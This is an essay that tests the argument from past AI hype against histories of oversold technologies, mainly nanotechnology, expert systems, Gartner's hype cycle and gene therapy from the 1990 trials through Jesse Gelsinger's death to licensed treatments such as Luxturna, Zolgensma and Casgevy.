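# Technologies That Were Oversold, Crashed and Later Worked, and What They Imply for Doubts About AI

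## The argument from past hype and the reply to it

Promoters of a new technology often promise far more than it can yet do. A crash often follows this hype, as funders withdraw, researchers move to other work, and applicants avoid naming the field in grant proposals. Artificial intelligence (AI) has gone through this more than once since the 1950s, and many scientists discount today's AI forecasts because they have heard similar ones before. A common reply is that experts wrote off other technologies after an early failure, and those technologies later worked. The usual examples are gene therapy, which treats disease by putting genes into a patient's cells; messenger RNA vaccines, which give cells a short-lived instruction to make a piece of a virus; and neural networks, programs of many simple connected units that learn from examples and that now underlie most AI.

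The physicist Richard Jones's doubts about AI grew out of his experience with nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. In *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, a review of a book by the astrophysicist Adam Becker, Jones recalls speaking at a meeting in San Francisco in 2005. Most people there believed in the engineer Eric Drexler's version of nanotechnology, in which tiny machines controlled by software would build objects atom by atom. They expected it to bring material abundance soon, and an end to disease and old age. Jones notes in *The slow road to digital matter* that the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that same year that full molecular nanotechnology would arrive around 2025 and superhuman AI in 2029. Jones now sees close to zero progress on Drexler's machines. He sees the same outlook behind current talk of superintelligence,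 now held by far richer and more powerful people, and he thinks AI is still a long way from the all-purpose oracle that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described.

Jones is not sceptical of everything, though, which makes him more credible than most. He grants that AI has made huge progress in twenty years, and he warns against calling anything impossible unless a law of physics forbids it. The history of nanotechnology also offers evidence for both sides. Jones points out that a different kind, modelled on biology, did work and supplied the particles that carry messenger RNA in the covid vaccines.

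Drexler's nanotechnology also prompted warnings of catastrophe. In *Techno-pipe dreams*, the science writer Philip Ball recalls that in 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, called for limits on technologies too dangerous to develop. One fear was that swarms of Drexler's machines would escape control and take the world apart, leaving only "grey goo". Ball finds present warnings about AI similar, and does not want people to fall for them again. But the claims that AI will become very capable, that this will happen soon, and that it could be catastrophic are separate, and some could be true even if others are false. A technology can arrive decades late and still be dangerous, so even if past hype justifies doubting a predicted date, it may not justify the same doubt about a warning.

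### The two arguments

Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reports encountering the sceptical argument in its simplest form: people have repeatedly over-hyped AI, so today's projections are probably too optimistic as well.

1. Public promises about AI have run well ahead of the technology more than once.
2. When promises about a technology, or about others like it, have repeatedly run ahead, the next promises usually do too.
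3. Current forecasts of very capable AI are promises of this kind.
4. So those forecasts deserve a much lower probability than they would if the earlier hype had never happened.

This is the hype-based discount. History supports its first premise, though less consistently than is often assumed. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years; it took forty for a machine to beat the reigning champion in a match. But some of the best-known examples of early hype are doubtful. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. Muehlhauser also cites a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists working in or near the field. About a quarter expected human-level machines within twenty years, while 42%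 expected them to take more than fifty, which would be after 2022.

Support for the second premise comes mostly from people who have lived through several rounds of hype. In *Only a Constellation of Stars*, the geneticist Jeffrey Reid (2026) criticizes the AI researcher and Nobel laureate Demis Hassabis, who says that his company Isomorphic Labs, which had just raised $2.1 billion, will "solve all disease". Reid places this claim at the end of 55 years of cure-all promises from respected institutions. None came true, he writes, though most produced real and fairly mundane progress. He blames incentives more than character, which strengthens the premise, because if the rewards for overpromising haven't changed, there is little reason to expect more accurate promises. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, complains more generally that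 far more technologies receive extraordinary hype than turn out to be extraordinary.

The third premise is easier to doubt. A founder raising money and an academic extending a trend line may predict the same year for different reasons. If so, the bad record of founders is poor evidence about the academic.

The reply mostly leaves the history of hype alone and disputes how much it should count.

1. Some oversold technologies crashed and later delivered.
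2. This happens often enough to matter.
3. The known cases resemble AI.
4. So past hype should lower forecasts about AI only a little.

A few good examples would establish the first premise. The second requires a count that includes the failures, so a list of successes is not enough. The third requires identifying what brought those technologies back and showing that AI has it too. The following sections test these steps in order, beginning with the three case histories.

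### Priors, base rates and reference classes

Both arguments are about probabilities and use three terms from statistics. A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before looking at the evidence specific to it. For example, a doctor may start from a one-in-a-hundred chance that a headache is serious before examining the patient. A base rate is how often something happens in a stated group of past cases. If 30 of the last 100 restaurants to open in a town closed within a year, the base rate of early closure is 30%. That group is the reference class. A new restaurant could belong to both "restaurants in this town" and "restaurants run by experienced cooks", and these reference classes may have different base rates.

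Much of the disagreement over AI is about which reference class to use. Reid uses promises to cure everything. Someone else might use all new technologies, all earlier forecasts about AI, or technologies that crashed but kept some researchers. Calculation can't determine which class to use, so anyone who states "the" base rate has already made a choice that others can dispute.

A history of hype may lower a forecast only slightly, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 20 of 100 technologies eventually deliver and 80 never do, and that promoters oversold 16 of the 20 successes and 72 of the 80 failures. Of the 88 oversold technologies, 16 delivered, or about 18%. An observer who hadn't heard about the hype would have put the chance of success at 20%.

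Now suppose that promoters oversold only 8 of the 20 successes, and still 72 of the 80 failures. Then 8 of 80 oversold technologies delivered, which is 10%, and news of the hype has cut the chance in half. The general rule is

odds after hearing of the hype = odds before × (share of successes with hype ÷ share of failures with hype).

The fraction is 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.89, in the first case and 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.44, in the second. The same rule applies to crashes, with "crashed" replacing "hyped".

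A sceptic who says that most new technologies fail may well be right, but that applies to technologies with little hype too. How much to discount a technology for being hyped depends on whether failures attract more hype than successes do. The reply is also limited, because gene therapy and the other recoveries show that some hyped technologies succeed, but not how many. Three successes are compatible with a small discount or a very large one.

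Distrusting a promoter is different from distrusting a technology. Someone who praises every invention equally gives no information about any of them, so the sensible response is to ignore the praise and return to the estimate one held before hearing it. Lowering that estimate needs a further reason, such as evidence that people hype hardest where they have least to show.

### The hype cycle

People who argue that a disappointing technology will recover often point to a graph that originated in a trade-magazine article for managers of company computing departments. *The Sociology of Technology Adoption* (Fosdick, 1992) plotted how useful a technology was to these departments over time, and how much publicity it got in articles, conferences, analysts' talks and advertisements. The publicity peaked first. For example, IBM's database program DB2 drew most of its attention between 1983 and 1985,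 but became usable only in 1987. By 1990, when the press had turned to other subjects, it led its market.

Fosdick explained hype by people's motives. Trade papers need headlines, vendors need the current buzzword on the box, and programmers oversell whatever they are working on. Analysts earn more from a talk on coming trends than from one on a mature product, and Fosdick said that he was an analyst himself. If he was right, publicity does not reflect technical judgement, so good and bad technologies should be hyped at similar rates, and the fraction in the rule above would be close to one.

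Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the consultancy Gartner, adapted the graph in a 1995 report, *When to Leap on the Hype Cycle*, and Gartner has published versions of it ever since. Her version is a single line with five stages, which Linden and Fenn (2003) describe in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*. The first stage, the technology trigger, is a breakthrough or public demonstration that gets people talking, usually before any usable product exists. Attention then climbs to the peak of inflated expectations, where suppliers multiply but almost nobody has adopted the technology. In the trough of disillusionment, early trials fail in public, suppliers merge or close, and the press loses interest except for cautionary tales. On the slope of enlightenment, the remaining users learn what the technology is good for, and later generations of products appear. The plateau of productivity is mainstream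 use, which Linden and Fenn date from when roughly 30% of the intended users have adopted the technology. In 2003 they thought bad publicity was pushing biometrics, such as fingerprint recognition, into the trough; fingerprint readers later became ordinary on phones.

They advised companies not to buy a technology merely because it was hyped, or to ignore one merely because it had disappointed. The second half of that advice is more or less the reply to the AI sceptic, given thirteen years before Muehlhauser wrote. They also named AI among their "phoenix" technologies, which cycle repeatedly between enthusiasm and disillusionment.

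The hype cycle gives handy names to the stages, but it can't support the reply's second premise, because the graph already assumes a recovery. Fosdick's usefulness curve was explicitly for a technology that *succeeds*, and he wrote that he could not verify the figure quantitatively. The technology writer David Gerard, who has watched promoters of blockchain (the shared ledger behind Bitcoin) use the graph to excuse one failure after another, argues that the trough is the worst time to cite a curve that goes up again, because evidence of a coming recovery is missing then. Gartner does allow for other endings. Linden and Fenn describe "ghost" technologies, which basically work but which too few people want, and "extinct" ones, which a competitor overtakes. Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies, 2024* (2024) comes with the remark that an innovation often takes three to five years to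 pass through the cycle "but some fall off along the way". A later section looks at how many do.

### Tests for a crash and for delivery

Loose definitions would let either side win the argument. If any bad year counts as a crash and any sale counts as delivering on a promise, nearly every technology has crashed and recovered.

A crash is a marked fall in a field's funding, researchers or reputation after its promises fail or it does harm. The fall should have been measurable at the time, in grants, staff, companies, clinical trials or papers. Slower growth does not qualify, and neither does a drop in press coverage alone, because coverage of DB2 fell while the product was coming to dominate its market. Reputation is the hardest of the three to measure. Records of a cancelled programme or a refused grant from the period are better evidence of it than the later memories of people who turned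 out to be right.

Delivery means a working product or result in real use that meets a substantial part of the original promise. Fosdick's article offers a simple test of real use. He told managers to look for users who could say "it works, because it worked for us", and to ask vendors for references they could check. A laboratory demonstration is not enough. Brooks's example shows how long it can take to get from one to the other. He first sat through a talk about a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich in 1987, and Waymo, the leading American operator of driverless taxis, now has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. Those taxis are in real use, though they are few beside the city's other cars. A technology can also deliver before it reshapes the economy, which Brooks estimates takes more than fifty years of deployment at scale. Gartner's 30% would also be an odd threshold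 for a treatment whose whole market is a few hundred patients with a rare disease.

The second half of the definition, about the promise, matters more. When Reid and colleagues launched the drug company Regeneron's genetics centre in 2014, they said it would help define disease targets and improve drug development. Reid calls these "verbs you can audit". The centre has since contributed more than forty drug targets and programmes, one of which led to a drug that American regulators approved in 2021 for an inherited form of high cholesterol. That is a clear success measured against the launch announcement, but the same results would look like a failure if the founders had promised to cure all disease.

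Expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists, were the leading AI product of the 1980s. They show that a technology can pass one half of the test, by proving useful, and fail the other, by falling far short of what was promised. By 1986, one expert system was saving the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year. According to Fosdick, promoters had said that ordinary programmers would be obsolete within a decade. Companies got a useful niche tool instead.

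It also helps to read the original promises, because people who look back on a disappointment tend to remember them as wilder than they were, which makes later results look less impressive. Fosdick remembered *Fortune* magazine as a cheerleader for expert systems in the mid-1980s. But a 1984 *Fortune* article that Muehlhauser quotes is unenthusiastic, and predicts that systems able to beat human experts routinely will be much rarer "than the hoopla suggests", though Fosdick may have had other articles in mind.

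A last difficulty is deciding which technology worked. The biological nanotechnology that Jones favoured delivered in vaccines, but nanotechnology in Drexler's sense did not deliver. Saying that "nanotechnology was oversold, crashed and then worked" would credit one research programme with another's result because the two share a name. The credit should go to the method that worked, and its results should be compared with what people had promised for that method.

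### Four things a sceptic may mean

After a crash, people say that the technology is finished. They may mean any of four things by it.

1. It will never work.
2. This method will not work.
3. It will not work soon.
4. The promises are exaggerated, or the work is not worth funding now.

AI has had many kinds of critics, including some who thought it could never work. The librarian Mortimer Taube argued in 1961 that machine intelligence was incompatible with a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel about the limits of formal proof. As Muehlhauser remarks, this argument is weak, since human brains are intelligent without breaking the theorem and Taube gives no reason why a machine could not be.

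The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus sounded much the same in 1965, when he wrote that various tasks were impossible for a "digital computer". His full report makes clear that he was attacking a method, because he meant a computer running the kinds of program that AI researchers were then writing. Muehlhauser expected the report to be poor but concluded that it was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Anyone who takes Dreyfus to have said that AI would never work will count him as wrong, although he was mostly right.

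Brooks is sceptical about dates. He notes that people declared neural networks dead many times over some sixty years of research, and he concludes that such things take decades, not that the field was a mistake. The computational biologist Steven Salzberg criticises exaggeration. In *AI badly needs a dose of skepticism*, he calls AI's recent advances amazing but rejects the claim that a model trained on DNA sequences can predict the effect of virtually any mutation. He objects that genes behave differently in cells that carry the same DNA, and that nobody will ever run enough experiments to check the claim. The second objection matters when scoring promises, because a claim that nobody can test can't be counted as a success or a failure.

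An invented case shows why the four need separate scores. In 1990 a company promises a paint that turns sunlight into electricity and will power every house by 2000. The paint fades within a month and the company folds. Ada writes that no paint will ever generate useful power. Ben says that the paint's dye will never survive outdoors. Carla says that nobody will sell such a paint before 2015. Dev says that the claim about powering whole houses is nonsense, and that the money would do more good in ordinary solar panels. In 2025 another firm starts selling a paint that uses a mineral instead of the dye and powers street lamps and garden sheds.

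Ada was wrong. Ben was right about the dye, and Carla was right about the date. Dev was right about the houses and may have been right about the money, depending on what the panels would have achieved with it. Yet the new firm's founder can truthfully tell an audience that the experts dismissed solar paint.

Stories about real technologies that were vindicated often follow this pattern, so the case histories score each field's sceptics on the four claims separately. The scores are relevant to different forecasts about AI. If a technology recovers after thirty years, sceptics who said it would never work were wrong, but those who said it would not work soon were right. Such a recovery therefore supports someone who doubts only that AI will transform the world in the next five years, even when it is cited against them.

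## Gene therapy after the death of Jesse Gelsinger

Many inherited diseases come from a single faulty gene. In principle, a doctor could treat them by giving the patient's cells a working copy, and one treatment might last for life because the cells would keep using it. The hard part is getting the gene into the cells, which don't readily take up loose DNA. Researchers mostly rely on a carrier called a vector, usually a virus stripped of its harmful genes and loaded with the one the patient needs.

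Doctors tried gene therapy on people well before they knew how to do it. According to the Science History Institute's podcast *Gene Therapy's Dark Ages* (2025), the physician Stanfield Rogers injected two German girls around 1970 with a rabbit virus, hoping it would supply an enzyme they lacked. The virus made no difference to their disease. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two people with an inherited blood disease over the objections of the local ethics committee. That failed too, and Cline lost years of research funding over it.

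The first approved gene therapy trial for an inherited disease began in 1990 at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). French Anderson and colleagues took white blood cells from two children who lacked adenosine deaminase (ADA), an enzyme without which the immune system fails, added a working gene and put the cells back. Immune cell counts rose in both children and enzyme activity rose in one, according to the review *Gene therapy on the move*. But both children also stayed on injections of the missing enzyme, so nobody could tell how much the new genes were contributing.

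The newspapers called it a breakthrough anyway. Anderson, the self-described "Captain Kirk of gene therapy", was a runner-up for *Time* magazine's Man of the Year. *Gene Therapy's Growing Pains* (Marshall, 1995) cites headlines from that year, including *Fortune*'s "The Birth of a Megamarket", and a Johns Hopkins University press release suggesting that gene therapy might one day repair ailing hearts. Large drug companies were also investing. An analyst quoted in Time's *Has Gene Therapy Stalled?* listed deals including Chiron's purchase of the gene therapy firm Viagene and Merck's investment in another, Vical.

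### The 1995 panel

At a public meeting in May 1995, Marshall reports, NIH director Harold Varmus said there was still "little or no evidence of therapeutic benefit" in patients or even in animals. Varmus then appointed a panel of scientists, none of whom ran a gene therapy company or trial, to work out whether the NIH was spending its money well.

That December, the panel's chairs, Orkin and Motulsky (1995), counted 106 approved studies and 597 people who had received genes in *Report and Recommendations of the Panel to Assess the NIH Investment*. The NIH was spending about $200 million a year, and industry more. No study had clearly shown that the treatment worked. Nobody had even permanently cured a genetic disease in an animal by adding genes to its body cells. Most of the so-called clinical trials were small experiments without proper controls, and many measured so little that a failure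 didn't help researchers decide what to try next.

Orkin and Motulsky blamed researchers and their sponsors for "overselling" gene therapy, and they worried that this could harm patients. Someone with cystic fibrosis, for example, might neglect ordinary lung care because they expected a cure soon. They also found shortcomings in every existing vector and a poor understanding of how the body reacts to them. In the cystic fibrosis trials, researchers had already underestimated the immune response to one vector, the adenovirus.

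The panel agreed unanimously that gene therapy had "extraordinary potential" in the long term, but it declined to say when the benefits would come. It advised the NIH to keep funding at its current level, with more basic research on vectors and on the diseases themselves. It also answered sceptics much as AI's defenders do now, by pointing out that bone marrow and organ transplants had needed more than two decades of development, with frequent failures and widespread scepticism. Industry researchers still disliked the report's tone, as Brown's *Industry Researchers Decry Tone Of NIH Gene Therapy Panel Report* describes, although Motulsky was saying publicly that the field had "great promise".

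Orkin recalled thirty years later, on the Science History Institute's podcast, that a couple of witnesses had taken a harsher view and told the panel the work was too flawed for the NIH to fund any of it. By his account, they were criticizing the quality of the experiments, and others told the same panel that gene therapy was the future of medicine.

### The trial in Philadelphia

The liver normally turns ammonia, a waste product of protein, into harmless urea. People with ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC) deficiency lack one of the enzymes that do this, so ammonia builds up and poisons the brain. Boys with no working enzyme usually fall into a coma within days of birth. Jesse Gelsinger of Tucson, Arizona, had a milder form, which he controlled with a low-protein diet and more than thirty pills a day. At eighteen he volunteered for a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania that could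 not be expected to help him, telling a friend he was doing it "to save the babies".

The researchers had considered starting with the babies but decided against it because the parents of a dying newborn could not consent freely. James Wilson gives this explanation in *Lessons learned from the gene therapy trial for ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency* (2009), his long account of the trial. He directed the university's Institute for Human Gene Therapy and sponsored the trial, so his account is well informed but far from neutral.

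The vector was a disabled adenovirus, a relative of the viruses that cause colds. At high doses, its first version had killed monkeys through liver damage and a clotting disorder. Wilson's team moved to a third version, which did less harm in mice, and set the highest human dose at one-seventeenth of the first-version dose that had badly harmed monkeys. They planned six groups of three volunteers. Each group received about three times the dose of the one before, from 2 billion virus particles per kilogram of body weight in the first group to 600 billion in the last. *Adenoviral Vectors for Gene Therapy of Hereditary Diseases*, a review, gives these doses and reports that only about 1% of liver cells took up the gene.

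The first volunteer received the vector in April 1997, and Gelsinger was the eighteenth. On 13 September 1999 doctors infused 38 trillion particles of it into the artery that fed his liver. By the next day he had jaundice and his ammonia level was rising. Inflammation spread through his body. His lungs and other organs failed, and he died 98 hours after the infusion.

Wilson's hypothesis is that proteins in the virus's outer shell set off the innate immune system, the body's fast first line of defence. If so, the improvements between the first and third versions would not have prevented the reaction, because they removed viral genes and left the shell unchanged. The hypothesis doesn't explain why a 19-year-old woman who had received the same dose had only a fever and flu-like symptoms. Researchers later mixed the vector with blood stored from Gelsinger before the infusion. Immune cells exposed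 to the mixture released very large amounts of an inflammatory signal, according to the review *Cytokine Responses to Adenovirus and Adenovirus Vectors*. Something already in his blood may have made the reaction worse, but the cause remains uncertain.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates American drug trials, set out its charges about the conduct of the trial in its *Notice of Opportunity for Hearing* (2002). The protocol required the team to halt the study after a single case of serious toxicity. Volunteers in earlier groups had developed serious rises in liver enzymes, a sign of liver damage, and the team had carried on. In October 1998, a monkey given the trial's own vector showed signs of the clotting disorder within two days, and researchers had to put down two others given related vectors. The team never added these results to the consent form. A month before Gelsinger's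 infusion, Wilson told the university's ethics board in his annual report that "all participants have remained well".

The trial's own rules should have excluded Gelsinger, because they required a blood ammonia level below 70 micromoles per litre. The FDA recorded readings of 114 and 91 in the three days before the infusion. The agency blacked out the patient's name, but Wilson confirms that the charge was about Gelsinger. Wilson describes Gelsinger's readings as fluctuating around the limit, but both of the readings the FDA recorded were well above it.

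Wilson says in his defence that the monkeys belonged to a separate cancer study and had received much higher doses, that the animal given the trial's own vector survived, and that the team meant to include the results in its next annual report. University officials made a similar argument in March 2000, and regulators rejected it, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *FDA rips into Penn gene study* (2000). Wilson now concedes that several of the allegations had merit, calls the failures "inexcusable", and concludes that anyone who wonders whether to report something should report it.

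Wilson's financial stake made all of this look worse. He had founded a gene therapy company, Genovo, which funded his institute, and the Science History Institute puts his share at $13.5 million in stock when another firm bought the company in 2000. The university settled with the government for about $500,000 without admitting wrongdoing. A properly run trial would have excluded Gelsinger and warned the other volunteers, but someone might still have died, because nobody then understood the reaction that killed him.

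### The children in Paris and London

Gene therapy's first clear success was already under way in Paris when Gelsinger died. Boys with X-linked severe combined immunodeficiency (SCID-X1) have a fault in the gene *IL2RG* that leaves them without T cells, which coordinate much of the immune system. Without treatment, they usually die of infection in their first year. *Immune Reconstitution After Gene Therapy Approaches in Patients With X-Linked Severe Combined* (Blanco, Izotova and colleagues, 2020) reviews twenty years of attempts to treat them. A bone marrow transplant from a matched sibling saves more than 90% of children with severe combined immunodeficiency, but fewer than a fifth have such a donor. With other donors, survival has been roughly 60% to 75%.

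In 1999 doctors at the Necker Hospital in Paris began treating boys who had no matched donor, and a team at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London soon followed. They took blood-forming stem cells from each child's marrow, exposed them in the laboratory to a retrovirus carrying a good copy of *IL2RG*, and returned them to the child. A retrovirus inserts its genes into the cell's DNA, so every descendant of a corrected cell inherits the good copy. In this disease the corrected cells also outgrow the faulty ones, so a modest number can rebuild much of the immune system.

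In July 2000, ten months after Gelsinger's death, an NIH working group on the safety of gene therapy reported that the treatment appeared to have corrected patients' disorder. Its report, *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000), also mentions promising results in haemophilia. So even an official inquiry into a death, held when the field's reputation was very low, did not dismiss gene therapy as hopeless.

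In 2002, one of the Paris children developed leukaemia. *Insertional oncogenesis in 4 patients after retrovirus-mediated gene therapy of SCID-X1* (2008) reports four cases among nine successfully treated boys in the French trial, between 31 and 68 months after treatment. Blanco and colleagues count six cases among twenty children across both trials over 2 to 14 years, and one of the six died.

The cause was where the virus had inserted itself. Each end of the retrovirus has a stretch of control DNA that strongly activates the virus's own genes. The enzyme that inserts the virus into the patient's DNA binds to proteins found at active genes, so the virus tends to land next to the controls of genes that are already in use. Researchers had expected it to land at random, which would seldom have put it anywhere dangerous. In several children it had landed near *LMO2*, a gene that can drive cancer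 in T cells. The viral control DNA turned *LMO2* on, and the affected cell started to multiply. Its descendants picked up further mutations over the following years until one of them became leukaemic.

Eighteen of the twenty children survived, although the public mostly heard that gene therapy gave children cancer. *Efficacy of gene therapy for X-linked severe combined immunodeficiency* (2010) found eight of nine French patients alive after a median of nine years. Survival after transplants from imperfectly matched donors was 60% to 75%, so gene therapy looks worth having even with the leukaemias, but twenty patients are too few to be sure and transplants have improved since.

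### How deep the crash went

The FDA acted first, shutting down all of the Pennsylvania institute's trials in January 2000. Scientific American reported that the institute later closed and that the eventual settlement barred Wilson from leading a clinical trial for five years. In January 2003, after the second French leukaemia, the FDA suspended 27 American trials that used retroviruses in blood stem cells. Researchers also halted a promising haemophilia trial because of immune reactions. Roberts, in *Gene Therapy's Fall and Rise (Again)*, lists this setback among the reasons for the new caution.

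The 2000s were grim for gene therapy researchers. Science News' *How gene therapy overcame high-profile failures* quotes Guangping Gao, who worked on vectors at the University of Pennsylvania, as calling the period a "five-to-10-year dark age". Jude Samulski of the University of North Carolina stopped using the words "gene therapy" and told people his lab worked on "biological nanoparticles". Regulators allowed a team in Milan, led by Maria Grazia Roncarolo, to enrol only one child at a time in a trial for ADA deficiency, and it took eight years to treat the first fourteen. Some labs closed, others changed subject, and foundations set up by the parents of sick children kept a few of the rest going.

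Most of this testimony comes from people who stayed in the field and turned out to be right, and they have reason to remember the bad years as worse than they were. Science News mentions funding cuts but gives no figure. The worldwide register of trials kept by the *Journal of Gene Medicine* shows that trials dipped in the early 2000s but did not stop. The claim that research nearly stopped is therefore less well supported than the suspended trials, the closed institute and the damage to the field's reputation. Those are documented, and they are enough for gene therapy to meet this report's test for a crash.

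By Science News's count, researchers treated almost 4,000 patients in 500 gene therapy trials over roughly the 1990s, with virtually no success. People noticed these poor results only after Gelsinger's death. "We were too confident. We were too optimistic," Anderson told ABC News that December. He added that the problem now was to avoid getting too depressed.

### Better ways to deliver a gene

The most important replacement for the adenovirus, the adeno-associated virus (AAV), was already available when Gelsinger died. Samulski had come across it in a virology book that listed it as causing no human disease. By 1994 he and a student, Xiao Xiao, had shown that a gene delivered by AAV kept working for an animal's lifetime. Colleagues found this hard to believe, since other vectors lasted only weeks before the immune system destroyed them, and the work was not published until 1996.

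Despite its name, AAV is not a kind of adenovirus. It usually leaves its DNA as a separate loop in the cell nucleus instead of inserting it into a chromosome, which lowers the risk of switching on a cancer gene. This suits cells that rarely divide, such as those of the retina, nerves and muscles, but in growing tissue the loops are diluted as cells multiply. AAV has room for only about 4,700 letters of DNA, whereas an adenovirus stripped of all its own genes can hold nearly 35,000, according to the review *The deLIVERed promises of gene therapy*. Many people also already have antibodies against AAV. During the field's slump after Gelsinger's death, Gao, Wilson and colleagues discovered new natural types of AAV, including one that can reach the nervous system from the bloodstream.

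For blood diseases, researchers still inserted a gene permanently but changed the virus that carried it. They cut the switch out of the virus's ends and put a milder one, taken from a human gene, inside. In a trial with nine SCID-X1 infants, eight survived, and seven of them regained working T cells, about as fast as children in the first trials had. Hacein-Bey-Abina, Pai and colleagues, in *A Modified γ-Retrovirus Vector for X-Linked Severe Combined Immunodeficiency*, found far fewer insertions clustered around *LMO2*. Later teams made the same change to lentiviruses, a group that includes HIV. These also insert themselves into DNA, but less often near the control regions of genes. *Gene therapy cures babies with bubble boy disease*, in Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News, reported that a lentiviral trial restored immunity in eight infants. That trial added a low dose of chemotherapy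 to make room in the marrow.

Lentiviral vectors are safer than the older retroviruses, but they can still cause cancer. Skysona, a lentiviral treatment for a fatal brain disease in boys, had led to blood cancers in 7 of 67 trial patients by 2024. *A case of T-cell acute lymphoblastic leukemia in retroviral gene therapy* reports that cancers have appeared up to 14.8 years after treatment with the older retroviruses, so five years without cancer is not very reassuring.

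Treating cells outside the body, as the Paris team did, avoids the kind of reaction that killed Gelsinger. Doctors can check the cells before returning them, and the patient never receives a large dose of virus. But the patient needs a transplant, often with chemotherapy. Gene editing goes further and changes the DNA a patient already has. The best-known tool, CRISPR, uses a short guide molecule to lead a cutting enzyme to a chosen place in the genome. A newer kind, the base editor, changes a single letter of DNA without cutting through both strands.

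### The treatments that reached patients

Luxturna uses AAV to treat an inherited blindness caused by faults in the *RPE65* gene. Surgeons inject the vector under the retina, so the dose is small and mostly stays in the eye. The pivotal trial, published in *The Lancet* in 2017, randomly assigned 21 people to receive treatment and 10 to wait a year. Participants walked an obstacle course at seven levels of light. A year later, the treated group could manage it in light almost two levels dimmer than before, while the others had barely changed. Thirteen of the 20 people who actually received treatment passed at the dimmest level, roughly that of a moonless summer night, and nobody in the waiting group did. The FDA licensed Luxturna in December 2017, and it went on sale for $850,000 a patient.

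Zolgensma treats spinal muscular atrophy, in which the nerve cells that control movement die. Without treatment, babies with the severe form never sit up, and most die or need permanent ventilation before the age of two. A single infusion delivers the missing gene to the nerves, using an AAV type from Wilson's laboratory. In the main American trial, all 22 babies received it because withholding it would have been hard to defend, and investigators compared them with 23 untreated babies from earlier records. At fourteen months, 20 of the 22 were alive without permanent ventilation, compared with 6 of the 23. By eighteen months, 13 of the 22 had sat unaided for thirty seconds, which none of the untreated babies ever did. Variation in the disease or rapid improvements in care, which can make comparisons with old records misleading, could not plausibly explain so large a gap. The FDA licensed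 Zolgensma in 2019. Several thousand children have since received it, and it earns more than $1 billion a year.

Casgevy was the first licensed treatment to use CRISPR. Britain approved it for sickle cell disease in November 2023, and the United States did so a few weeks later. In sickle cell disease, faulty haemoglobin bends red blood cells out of shape, and they block blood vessels. Doctors remove the patient's blood stem cells and use CRISPR to disable a switch that turns off fetal haemoglobin, the form people make before birth. Fetal haemoglobin then takes over from the faulty kind. The trial's patients had at least two severe pain crises a year before treatment. Of the 30 who had been followed for long enough, 29 went at least twelve months without one. The approach rests on work from the laboratory of Stuart Orkin, who had been working on the problem since the 1970s and had co-chaired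 the sceptical panel in 1995.

All three meet this report's test for delivery, because they are in real use and each does much of what gene therapists had promised for the disease it treats.

### The position in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a drug designed for him alone. He had CPS1 deficiency, which disables the step just before OTC in the same chain of reactions, so ammonia was building up in his blood as it had in Gelsinger's. A team from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia and the University of Pennsylvania, Wilson's old employer, built a base editor to correct his mutation, and he received the first dose about six months after his diagnosis. Tiny particles of fat, rather than a virus, carried the editor's instructions to his liver. After three doses he could eat more protein and needed half as much medication. His doctors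 thought a liver biopsy too risky, so they don't know how many cells they corrected, and he is only one patient. That November the FDA's leaders proposed a way to license such made-to-order treatments on evidence from a handful of people.

More patients died the same year. Sarepta's Elevidys uses AAV to treat Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease of boys. Two teenagers who could no longer walk died of liver failure after receiving it. Drug Discovery News' *Weekly Rundown* covered the FDA's response to a third death that summer, that of a man in a trial of a different Sarepta treatment with the same type of vector. Sarepta paused shipments of Elevidys for several days. The FDA later limited the drug to patients who can still walk and added its strongest warning about liver damage.

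Researchers had foreseen this problem too. Muscle makes up so much of the body that treating it takes a very large dose. Elevidys delivers about 130 trillion vector copies per kilogram, some 200 times what Gelsinger received, though it uses AAV, a much milder virus, so the difference in dose doesn't directly measure the difference in risk. This time the animal results were public. In 2018 Wilson's laboratory reported severe reactions in monkeys and pigs after high doses of AAV, and PLOS's *A hiccup in gene therapy progress* (2018) discussed them as a possible warning for treatments then succeeding in children. Four boys died in a trial for another muscle disease in 2020 and 2021.

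Other gene therapies worked, but hardly anyone bought them. Glybera, the first gene therapy licensed in Europe, cost about €1 million and treated a rare disorder of fat digestion. It reached a single paying patient before its maker let the licence lapse in 2017. Bluebird Bio withdrew Zynteglo, a treatment for an inherited anaemia, from Europe in 2021 after failing to agree a price with Germany. Pfizer dropped its haemophilia treatment Beqvez in February 2025, ten months after American approval, because few patients and doctors wanted it. Haemophilia already has good conventional drugs, and a one-off treatment that costs $3.5 million and may wear off is hard to sell. Several of these products fit Linden and Fenn's category of "ghost" technologies, which work but find few users, fairly well.

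No regulator had licensed a gene therapy for OTC deficiency by early 2026. Ultragenyx tested an AAV treatment in an early trial with 11 participants, some of whom benefited, and a news report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society noted no serious safety problems. The treatment has since moved to a larger placebo-controlled trial. Another company, iECURE, is treating babies with the disease, the patients Gelsinger had volunteered to help. It uses technology from Wilson's laboratory to insert a working OTC gene at a chosen place in their DNA. According to BioWorld's *Hope in OTC as iECURE's in vivo gene editing trial shows first*, a boy of six and a half months responded well.

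### What the promises and the sceptics got right

The megamarket predicted in 1995 was supposed to come from common diseases. Orkin and Motulsky found that most of the studies they counted were for cancer, not inherited disorders, and they expected companies to focus even more on diseases with many patients. The gene therapies that have arrived are mostly for rare conditions. Regulators in the United States and Europe have licensed none for AIDS or ordinary heart disease, although treatments that edit cholesterol genes are in early trials.

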